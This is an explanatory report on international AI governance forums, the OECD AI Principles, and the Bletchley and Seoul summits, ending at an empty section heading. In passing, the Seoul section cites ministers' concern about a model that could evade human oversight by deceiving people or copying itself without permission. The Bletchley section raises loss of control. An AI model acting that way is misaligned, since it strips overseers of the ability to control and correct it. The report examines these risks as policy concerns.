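# International AI policy forums: the OECD AI Principles, the AI summits and their influence on governments

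## What international AI forums are and how their texts could influence governments

International AI policy forums are standing bodies and recurring meetings in which governments agree on texts or joint actions on artificial intelligence. Since 2019, governments have used them to agree on principles, declarations, codes of conduct and one treaty. Nearly all of these texts are non-binding, or what lawyers call soft law, so a government can ignore one without breaking any law.

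Governments continue to write joint texts on AI. On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies issued the Paris Call, a declaration on the most capable AI models. In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée (the French president's office), the signatories trace their work to a G7 process that began in 2023, pledges that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and two further meetings in 2026. It is harder to tell whether these texts have changed what governments do. That depends first on who meets where and what they can agree on.

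### The forums

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich democracies, with a secretariat of more than 3,500 people by its own count. The G7 and the G20 are groups of governments with no charter or permanent staff, chaired by a different country each year. The AI summits are even less formal. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva due in June 2027. Almost every state belongs to the United Nations. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union.

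| Forum | Members | How it decides | What it can issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 countries; the EU takes part | Consensus in a Council with one representative per member | Binding Decisions; non-binding Recommendations, open to non-members |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU takes part | Consensus among leaders or ministers | Non-binding communiqués, principles and codes |
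| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus among leaders or ministers | Non-binding declarations |
| AI summit series | No fixed membership; the host invites | Each government chooses whether to endorse the text | Non-binding declarations; company pledges alongside |
| United Nations | 193 states | General Assembly: one vote per state. Security Council: 15 members, five with a veto | Non-binding Assembly resolutions; Council decisions that can bind; treaties |
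| Council of Europe | 46 European states | Committee of Ministers, by consensus or vote | Treaties, some open to other states; non-binding recommendations |

The forums' memberships overlap considerably. France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom belong to all six, while China and India belong to the G20 and the UN but not to the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe. Texts can pass from one forum to another through these shared members. The OECD Council adopted its principles on AI in May 2019. A month later, according to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the G20's leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. China thus came to support much of the substance of a text written by an organisation it does not belong to.

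Other bodies are also entering the field. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a World AI Cooperation Organization that China is setting up in Shanghai and a US-led partnership on technology supply chains called Pax Silica. Military AI has its own meetings, mainly the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain and the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

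### Adhering, endorsing, signing and ratifying

News reports often use "signed" for anything a government has put its name to, which hides differences in what the government has committed to.

A government *adheres* to an OECD Recommendation by formally committing to it, and non-members can adhere too. A Recommendation is a "political commitment", and other adherents may expect a government to do its best to carry it out. OECD Decisions, by contrast, bind every member that did not abstain. The principles on AI had 47 adherents, including the EU, when the OECD (2024) announced their revision.

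A government *endorses* a summit declaration by letting the host list its name. Endorsement requires no parliamentary vote and creates no legal duty, and there is usually no formal procedure for leaving. Companies can also endorse this kind of declaration, as they did with the Paris Call, though they could not join a treaty.

*Signing* is normally only the first step in joining a treaty. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, a signature that is subject to ratification does not yet bind the state. It shows that the state is willing to continue the process and obliges it to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it *ratifies*, which gives it time after signing to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that never signed can sometimes *accede*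 later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty can have many more signatures than ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* presents the organisation's 2024 convention as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. Eunews reported that the convention needs five ratifications before it becomes binding.

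### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

Treaties are slow, and in some countries they have become very hard to conclude. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) traces the shift from treaties to non-binding agreements in the United States, where a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama about five. When a congressional committee asked John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, he answered, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway collected more than three thousand non-binding US agreements, a category that includes G7 and G20 communiqués. Their survey of experts and officials abroad found that many other countries have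 moved the same way.

Non-binding agreements appeal to governments mostly because they are flexible. An American president can make one on practically any topic without asking Congress, and can leave it with fewer consequences than a binding agreement. Drafting is also quicker. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told the researchers that State Department lawyers usually approve such a text by email, perhaps with a request to change "shall" to "intend to". Hathaway adds in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that such agreements may be better suited to fast-moving technology, and that governments may take more risks in a text they regard as the start of a longer relationship.

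A non-binding text can still lead to legal change, provided that the executive already has the authority to make it. After concluding the Iran agreement, for example, the Obama administration carried out its side by waiving sanctions under powers that Congress had already granted. However, Bradley and colleagues note that flexibility can make a commitment less credible, and Hathaway warns that governments can use non-binding agreements to avoid democratic scrutiny.

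### Five channels of influence

If the text creates no duty, something other than law has to do the work. There are five plausible channels.

International AI forums can influence governments most directly through the people who draft legislation. A ministry that needs a legal definition of an AI system can write its own or use one that dozens of governments have already agreed on. The OECD offers such a definition, which its Council revised in November 2023 to make clear that it covered systems that generate content. Copying it saves effort and makes the OECD's influence visible in the statute. That influence may go little further, since two countries can share a definition of AI and attach quite different duties to it, or none.

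Officials also look at what their peers are doing. The OECD keeps a public database of national AI policies that lets anyone compare countries' strategies, and its Digital Policy Committee must report to the Council on how adherents are carrying out the Recommendation. A minister whose country lags in such a comparison can cite it to a reluctant finance ministry. The pressure is intermittent because the committee's next report is due within five years of the latest revision, and later reports are due at least every ten years.

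Reputation is the channel of influence that diplomats mention most. If a government breaks a public promise, others may trust its next one less. Bradley and colleagues point out that international law also often relies on reputation, reciprocity and coordination because courts and penalties are scarce, so binding and non-binding agreements can work in similar ways. But someone has to be able to show that the government broke its promise, which is much harder if it promised to "promote" trustworthy AI than if it promised to open a testing body by a stated date. More fundamentally, *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) cites extensive research on human rights and development suggesting that many reluctant states approve lofty goals mainly to deflect criticism or receive aid.

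Some texts have a lasting effect by creating an organisation. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members presented their first report in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has a three-year remit and can keep publishing evidence even if the governments that voted for it lose interest. How long such a body lasts depends on its founding terms. The General Assembly also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that its mandate covers only one more session, in 2027.

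Finally, a shared text can let states coordinate. This works without enforcement when each state does better by doing what the others do. For example, countries that collect reports of AI accidents learn more from one another if they all define an "incident" in the same way, and once they have agreed on a definition, none of them gains much by departing from it. But if a text limits how capable a model companies may build, each state might gain by letting its own firms exceed the limit while others hold back, and without monitoring or penalties it has little reason not to. So shared texts should work best for coordinating definitions, test methods and reporting formats, and worst for limits that a state could gain by breaking.

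### Telling influence from coincidence

Almost every claim about what these forums have achieved faces the attribution problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether a forum's text caused a government to act. Suppose a government begins drafting an AI law in January 2023, endorses a summit declaration calling for AI rules that November, and sees its parliament pass the law in 2025. An analyst who counts the laws that followed endorsements will credit the declaration, even if the law would have passed without it.

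Governments tend to agree to things they already intend to do. Some international agreements "simply ratify the status quo ante", the state of affairs that existed before (Raustiala, 2017, *Form and Substance in International Agreements*). A government can also shape the international text by writing its own draft law into it. Or a separate event may drive both the national law and the international text. For example, a striking new AI product can alarm legislators and summit hosts in the same month.

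The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, for example, dates from 13 June 2024, before the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on 5 September 2024. The EU ratified the convention in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In a formal declaration reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, it stated that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. A simple tally would count the EU as a party that joined a treaty and has a law to carry it out, but would miss that the law came before the signature. At the signing, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described the convention as in line with the AI Act, according to Eunews, which suggests that any influence ran from the law to the treaty.

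Dated drafts are the most helpful evidence that a forum influenced a law, because they show whether the bill changed after the forum's text appeared. Unusual wording that appears first in the forum's text and then in the statute also helps, as do records in which officials give the text as a reason for acting. Researchers call the search for such causal links process tracing. Comparison with similar governments that stayed out is useful but can mislead, because governments that join are often keener to act in the first place. The most convincing case would be a reluctant government that took a burdensome step it had not planned, soon after agreeing to a text that called for it.

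Benveniste and colleagues applied tests of this kind to environmental agreements. They looked for specific, ambitious goals with no legal force, such as the aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C, and asked whether states then made costly changes that they would not otherwise have made. Of 73 clusters of environmental treaties, eight contained such goals. The goals could have influenced policy in only two of those eight, on acid rain in Europe and on the ozone layer, and there they mostly encouraged states that were already willing to act.

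That is a discouraging precedent for AI, though not a decisive one. Most AI texts are vaguer than the goals in the study, and by the study's reasoning, vague language is less likely to stand out and change anything. But the study set out to isolate the effect of the goal itself, and treated new negotiating forums, monitoring bodies and the copying of terms into domestic law as separate mechanisms. It is therefore much more relevant to whether a statement can move governments by example or reputation than to the effects of the institutions and shared definitions that a forum may leave behind.

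### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles, Osaka |
| June 2020 | Global Partnership on AI |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima process principles and code of conduct |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park |
| 8 November 2023 | OECD Recommendation, revised definition |
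| 21 March 2024 | First UN General Assembly resolution on AI |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD Recommendation, revised principles |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention, opening for signature |
| 22 September 2024 | UN Global Digital Compact |
| 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| 26 August 2025 | UN resolution on the scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
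| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratification of the Council of Europe convention |
| 15–17 June 2026 | G7 summit, Évian |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization agreement, Shanghai |
| 23 September 2026 | UN Security Council meeting on AI |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call |

The people who built these forums never agreed on their purpose. Supporters of voluntary standards, who take the OECD as their model, want common principles that each country can adapt to its own laws. The founders of the summit series wanted governments and companies to concentrate on severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The hosts in Paris and New Delhi thought that agenda too narrow and added jobs, access and development. Many governments at the UN, and China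 in its own proposals, hold that every state should help make the rules for a global technology. Advocates of treaties and red lines, meaning uses or capabilities that no one may pursue, think voluntary promises are too weak for the danger. The United States government under President Trump rejects global governance of AI and prefers national policy and partnerships it chooses itself.

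## The case for voluntary standards: the OECD AI Principles

Supporters of voluntary standards think that governments with very different laws and economies will adopt more similar AI policies if each can do so in its own way. Their model is the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, usually known as the OECD AI Principles, which was the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

### Drafting the Recommendation

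The OECD began working on AI in 2016 with a forum on the technology's future, and held a conference on AI policy the next year. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to convene experts to work out which principles would lead people to trust and adopt AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved the text at a special meeting in March. By the OECD's account, the Council adopted it on 22 May 2019, only a year after the committee decided to convene the group.

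The drafters wanted people to trust and use AI, and they thought that use depended on trust. The preamble refers to making trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The case for a voluntary text rests partly on the hope that customers will prefer trustworthy systems, which would give companies a commercial reason to follow the principles even though no law compels them.

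Forty-two countries joined the OECD AI Principles at the start, 36 of them OECD members, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019). The United States joined, but China and several EU states, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, did not. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, lists the six non-members that joined as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members.

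Six of the G20's 19 countries had not joined the Recommendation in May: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The G20 AI Principles, which leaders welcomed at Osaka in June, gave these six a first but weak link to the OECD's text. Welcoming the G20 principles did not make a government an adherent to the Recommendation, and the OECD's implementation reports to its Council cover adherents.

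### The ten provisions

The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles about how AI should work and how people should use it. Governments that adhere to the Recommendation agree to promote these principles and put them into practice. The OECD also addresses the principles directly to "AI actors", its term for the organisations and individuals with an active role in an AI system's life, from design to retirement. These can include companies that haven't signed the Recommendation. The second half contains five recommendations for governments alone.

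| Provision, as revised in 2024 | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| **Principles for all** | |
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to extend human abilities, include under-represented groups, reduce inequality and protect the environment |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Respect equality, privacy and labour rights throughout a system's life; provide safeguards such as human oversight; address false information that AI amplifies |
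| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; explain what it can and cannot do and, where feasible, how it reached a result; let people it harms challenge that result |
| Robustness, security and safety | Avoid unreasonable risks in normal use and foreseeable misuse; be able to override, repair or retire a harmful system |
| Accountability | Answer for how a system works; keep records of data and decisions; manage risks at every stage |
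| **Recommendations to governments** | |
| Research and development | Consider long-term public funding; encourage private funding, open-source tools and open datasets |
| An ecosystem for AI | Foster access to data, computing power, networks and means of sharing knowledge |
| The policy environment | Consider controlled settings for testing AI; focus rules on outcomes; review existing rules; work with other jurisdictions so that rules fit together |
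| Skills and jobs | Train people to use AI; support displaced workers; promote responsible use at work |
| International co-operation | Share knowledge; promote global technical standards; develop comparable indicators |

Much of the second half is economic policy. A government can pay for research, build data centres and train workers without constraining companies, and would often want to do so anyway. By contrast, the principles on rights, transparency and safety can cost companies money. In its *Report on the Implementation of the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, the OECD (2024) found that investing in research and building skills were among policymakers' main priorities in national AI strategies. So a country can show plenty of activity under the Recommendation while doing little about its more demanding parts.

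### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The OECD wrote the original text before chatbots such as ChatGPT brought generative AI to the general public, and has revised it twice since.

The first revision changed only the definition of an AI system. The digital policy committee approved new wording on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The new wording defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, which now include content as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, which helps to cover systems that acquire aims in training that no programmer wrote down. The other edits clarified that input can come from machines as well as people, and that some systems continue to change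 after deployment. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention adopted this definition.

Ministers adopted the second revision on 3 May 2024, after a review of the Recommendation's first five years. The OECD (2024) said the revision responded to general-purpose and generative AI and dealt more directly with privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity (the reliability of the information people receive).

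Under the change to the safety principle, people should be able to override an AI system, repair it or take it out of service safely if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. The OECD's press release described "robust mechanisms and safeguards" for doing this, but the adopted text is softer, with mechanisms to be in place "as appropriate".

Generative AI also makes it easy to produce convincing falsehoods, so under the revised text, AI actors should address false and misleading information while respecting freedom of expression. Safeguards should now cover uses the developer did not intend, and both deliberate and accidental misuse. The OECD moved risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle, where it also asked companies to work with their suppliers and users. It added an explicit reference to environmental sustainability. Because national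 AI policies were multiplying, it put more emphasis on interoperability, so that companies and regulators could work across borders without conflicting rules.

Other edits were much smaller. The review had suggested mentioning social protection for workers who lose their jobs and replacing "metrics" with "indicators", and both changes appear in the text.

The revised Recommendation still contains no tests, numerical thresholds or banned uses. It also applies the same principles to every AI system, however capable. During the review, some adherents suggested assessing whether the principles worked for frontier models, and one thought additional standards and ways of checking systems were needed to tackle the risks of those models.

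### Who has adhered

At the end of 2023, the adherents to the Principles were the 38 OECD members and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The EU joined at the 2024 revision, bringing the total to 47.

The principles probably now have 48 adherents. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, becoming one of ten non-members of the OECD to do so, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). That count is correct if it includes the EU. The OECD's overview of the principles still listed 47 adherents in late November 2026, apparently because nobody had updated it.

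China is the most important country that has not signed up to the OECD AI Principles. At the end of 2023, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa had not signed up either, and Egypt was the only African country that had.

### How the OECD follows up

The OECD's digital policy committee created a Working Party on AI Governance in 2022. Its government delegates prepare the implementation reports and work on practical guidance. An informal network of experts, which the OECD launched in February 2020, advises them. By 2024 the network had more than 400 members in six groups, covering subjects such as AI incidents, computing capacity and privacy.

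The AI Policy Observatory, the website that hosts the OECD's database of national policies, also launched in February 2020. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact point in each participating government to report new policies. In January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. It has since grown to 2,297 initiatives from more than 80, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents a newer tool built on the same data.

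The observatory also tracks press reports of harm or near-harm from AI. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, told the New Delhi summit that these reports had risen from an average of 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). The count reflects media attention as well as harm, so the increase in harm could be smaller or larger.

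The OECD has reported on implementation in 2021, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 report found that 41 adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. It also concluded that governments needed to do more to monitor AI's effects on jobs and to regulate its use at work. By June 2025 the OECD was beginning to supplement its general principles with texts on particular problems. Its Council had adopted a Recommendation on information integrity. Its committees were drafting another on AI in the labour market, as the OECD (2025) told ministers in its annual update on standards.

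### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France had announced plans for an international panel on AI in December 2018, while the OECD's experts were still meeting. The Global Partnership on AI, which the two countries founded, began work in June 2020 with the OECD as its host. It brought governments and outside experts together to carry out research and pilot projects on responsible AI. The OECD was better placed to write standards and compare policies, so the two bodies did complementary work, though their subjects and members overlapped.

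The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI merged their work in July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi that India chaired. The combined partnership kept the Global Partnership's name and took the OECD AI Principles as its basis. By the OECD's count, it had 44 member countries at the time of the merger: the OECD's own 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46.

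The merger matters most for India, Senegal and Serbia, which had not adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023 but now have a formal place in the OECD's work on AI. When the OECD designed its policy toolkit in late 2025, for instance, it asked for written comments from delegates of the partnership's countries as well as its own members.

### The argument for leaving the principles non-binding

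The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the organisation's AI blog about the 2024 revision, argues that because the principles are not binding, each government can fit them to its own culture, economy and legal system "at a manageable pace". According to the post, governments that adopt them still make a strong commitment, and the OECD follows their progress and helps them learn from one another. Over time, national rules may differ without conflicting.

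Suppose one country passes a law requiring banks to explain why an AI system refused someone a loan, and another relies on guidance from its banking regulator. Both countries are acting on the transparency principle. A bank operating in both might be able to satisfy the two authorities with the same records, if they define "AI system" and "explanation" in roughly the same way. A treaty's drafters would have had to choose between the two approaches or find wording loose enough to allow both.

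The OECD's wording follows the same logic. According to the blog post, the OECD avoided "ethics" because ethical beliefs vary between cultures, and chose terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" as clearer and easier to act on. This is only half convincing, since people in different countries can disagree about fairness as deeply as about ethics. "Transparency" is a better example because it is easier to check whether a company told someone that they were talking to a machine.

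Voluntary standards can also be updated faster than treaties. The Council adopted its new definition of AI about three weeks after the committee approved it, whereas a treaty amendment would usually have had to wait for ratification.

The OECD also cites its record. It has about 270 legal instruments in force, the vast majority of them non-binding. In its 2025 update, it attributes what it calls their high level of implementation to their basis in evidence, their adoption by consensus, and the toolkits and periodic reviews it provides to support them. But if consensus means that every member can block a text, members can keep out whatever they do not intend to do, and high implementation may show only that the standard was easy to meet.

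The OECD also has binding instruments, including a Decision on shipments of waste and, among its best-known, a convention against bribing foreign officials. Each country could gain by breaking a common rule against bribery. Most of the AI Principles do not create that temptation, though costly safety measures might.

### Objections and the OECD's replies

Some of the clearest criticism of the principles' vagueness comes from governments that have adopted them. When the OECD questioned adherents for its 2024 report, most respondents said adhering had helped them, mainly as a guide for national policy and a basis for international alignment. The main difficulty, reported by some, was turning such broad principles into practical measures. Several thought the principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without additional steps such as regulation. These answers are in tension with the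 blog post's claim that the OECD had chosen "actionable, clear standards".

The loose wording of the OECD AI Principles makes it difficult to hold governments to them. The Principles state that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" risks but do not define what is reasonable. In four places, the text asks governments only to "consider" something, such as public investment in research, and a government would hardly damage its reputation by falling short of that.

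The OECD replies that broad principles last longer in a fast-moving field, and that more detailed guidance can fill them in. Much of its recent work provides that detail. In February 2026 it published due diligence guidance for companies, a voluntary six-step process for finding and managing risks. According to G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD*, the guidance covers the whole chain from mining critical minerals to the effects on end users. The OECD also runs the reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima process, and in September 2026 it published *Agentic AI in organisations*, which adds evidence from interviews with organisations that use AI agents.

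Guidance makes the principles easier to apply but no more demanding. In research for the policy toolkit, officials told the OECD that they had little trouble matching their national plans to the AI Principles, but needed more help identifying which policies they lacked. If almost any plan fits the principles, fitting them is weak evidence that a plan is good.

A second complaint is that rich countries wrote the rules. Non-members that adhere have no seat on the Council that adopts and revises the text, so a government in Africa or South Asia may reasonably ask why it should treat the result as a global standard. The OECD can point to the G20 principles, the wider Global Partnership and the non-members that chose to adhere. It also designed the toolkit through workshops in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, and changed the design in response to participants' feedback.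 African participants, for example, found the phrase "inclusive ecosystem" much easier to work with once the OECD split it into concrete subjects such as computing, connectivity and data.

Such consultation improves the tools but does not give those countries a vote on the Recommendation. However, the OECD does not present itself as a substitute for a universal forum. In April 2026 it submitted proposals to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where it supported the Dialogue's aims and stressed compatibility between different approaches to governing AI.

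The most serious objection for anyone judging whether the principles work is that progress is self-reported. Governments voluntarily supply the entries in the policy database, and OECD analysts help check them, but the secretariat does not assess whether the policies are effective. The evidence from the 2024 questionnaire is also thin. There were 46 adherents at the time, but the report's chart of the main risks they saw in advanced AI draws on only seven replies, and its chart of opportunities on 17.

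Governments have an incentive to report many policies to the observatory. At the New Delhi summit, the head of Saudi Arabia's AI authority announced that the country had joined the Global Partnership. Zawya's (2026) account of the speech said that Saudi Arabia ranked third in the world for contributions to the observatory, with more than 60 policies. Saudi Gazette had earlier listed the third place among the country's achievements without explaining that it was for contributions. The ranking is based on how many entries officials filed and doesn't measure what the policies did.

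The OECD's main answer is the OECD.AI Index, which the OECD (2026) published in February to track how far countries have carried out the Recommendation. A group of experts took two years to develop the index, which combines statistics with qualitative measures. It improves on counting policies because countries can be compared on a common set of indicators.

The OECD warns that the index is neither a country ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation. Its five components correspond to the five recommendations to governments, so it has no separate component for the principles on rights, transparency, safety or accountability. The toolkit's designers went further, avoiding numerical scores and anything resembling a compliance audit. They did so partly because participants in the workshops and interviews, many of them government officials, did not want the OECD to rank governments against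 a single standard.

The index also covers only OECD members for now, so Saudi Arabia receives no score, although it has 60 or more policies in the database. The OECD hopes to include other adherents when it has comparable data.

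## The case for summits on severe risks: Bletchley Park and Seoul

The OECD AI Principles apply equally to spam filters and the most capable AI models. In 2023 the British government took a narrower approach, convening selected governments and companies to concentrate on the gravest risks from frontier AI.

### Why Britain called a summit

In 2018, a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit on AI ethics, which it hoped would be held in London by the end of 2019. The idea returned in a different form after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On 30 May 2023, researchers and executives published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. They also met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI, as Ritchie,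 Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Sunak announced the summit in June.

National ambition was also a motive. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. He told an industry audience in June that the country had to act quickly to remain one of the world's technology capitals (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023).

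Rishi Sunak made the public case for the Bletchley Park summit a week before it began, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that only the companies building advanced models were testing their safety, while competing to build the best models fastest, and that even they did not always understand what their models might become able to do. He said that only governments could properly assess threats to national security, and that they needed to work together because AI crosses borders. But he ruled out rushing to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would instead set up a public body to test models and use the summit to seek agreement on what the risks were.

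*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, sets out the two kinds of risk that officials chose for the agenda. One was misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that people had meant to align with their intentions. Officials accepted that bias, misinformation and mass automation mattered, but thought that national governments and existing forums, including the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better placed to deal with them.

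They also planned for only about 100 participants, to keep the discussion focused. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, denied that this was an attempt to "pull up the drawbridge". According to UKTN (2023), a technology news site, he said the aim was to scrutinise the companies building potentially dangerous systems.

### Bletchley Park, 1 and 2 November 2023

The most awkward question about the guest list was whether to invite China. Hawks in Sunak's party opposed an invitation, and accusations of Chinese spying in Parliament made the decision harder. Ritchie and colleagues report that Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, but did not know whether Beijing would accept. China accepted, and its delegation endorsed the declaration on the first day. It did not attend the second day, which Britain reserved for a small group of countries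 "with shared values", according to Kinnard's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (2023), an Associated Press report.

About 150 people came. The UK government (2023) listed 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society organisations, and seven international bodies, including the UN and the OECD, as guests. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences were listed alongside the large American developers.

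Before the summit, Britain pressed other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). It largely succeeded, as 28 countries and the EU agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

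The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies that reflected them, while accepting that those policies might differ. They said frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. They also resolved to support an international research network and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration sets no budget and no deadline for governments to change policy. New Zealand, which was invited but was not among the original 28, joined in October 2024.

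The second day dealt with testing. Ten countries and the EU took part, as did ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair, records the outcome. Governments planned, "depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own capacity to test models. They accepted a growing role in seeing that outside experts evaluated frontier models before and after release. They would share results with other countries where it was safe, and work towards common methods and eventually common standards.

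In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), Sunak described this as a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The chair's statement is weaker. Its participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, but it gives governments no right to see a model or block its release. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies went slightly further in discussion and agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

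The same summary records ideas that participants left for later summits. Several thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Others suggested presuming that models, at least those above a certain level of capability, were dangerous until their developers had shown them to be safe. Participants also proposed that governments test models early in training and that any AI used in critical infrastructure have an infallible off-switch.

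Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and the countries present backed an international scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two meetings.

### Seoul, 21 and 22 May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit and kept the invitation list from Bletchley. China was again invited only to the ministers' session, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the leaders' session, some participants were asked to report on how they were fulfilling the commitments they had made six months earlier.

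At Seoul, the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley issued the leaders' text, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They listed innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and in an annex they supported closer cooperation between public institutes working on AI safety.

On the same day, 16 companies, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models' risks, decide which risks would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. They also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Companies have kept these pledges unevenly, but it was unusual for rivals from several continents to accept the same list.

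Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer text the next day. China joined the discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either, but Mexico and New Zealand did. Ritchie and colleagues describe China as refraining from the leaders' declaration, but China was not invited to that session, so the missing signature on the ministerial text is better evidence of its reluctance. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, notes that China took part in person and gives no reason why it did not sign.

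The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the most specific promise of either summit. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without adequate safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Their two examples were a model that could meaningfully help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

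The ministers stated only an ambition to work on proposals. The British press release went further, describing the text as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines on AI risk".

### The argument for a small meeting

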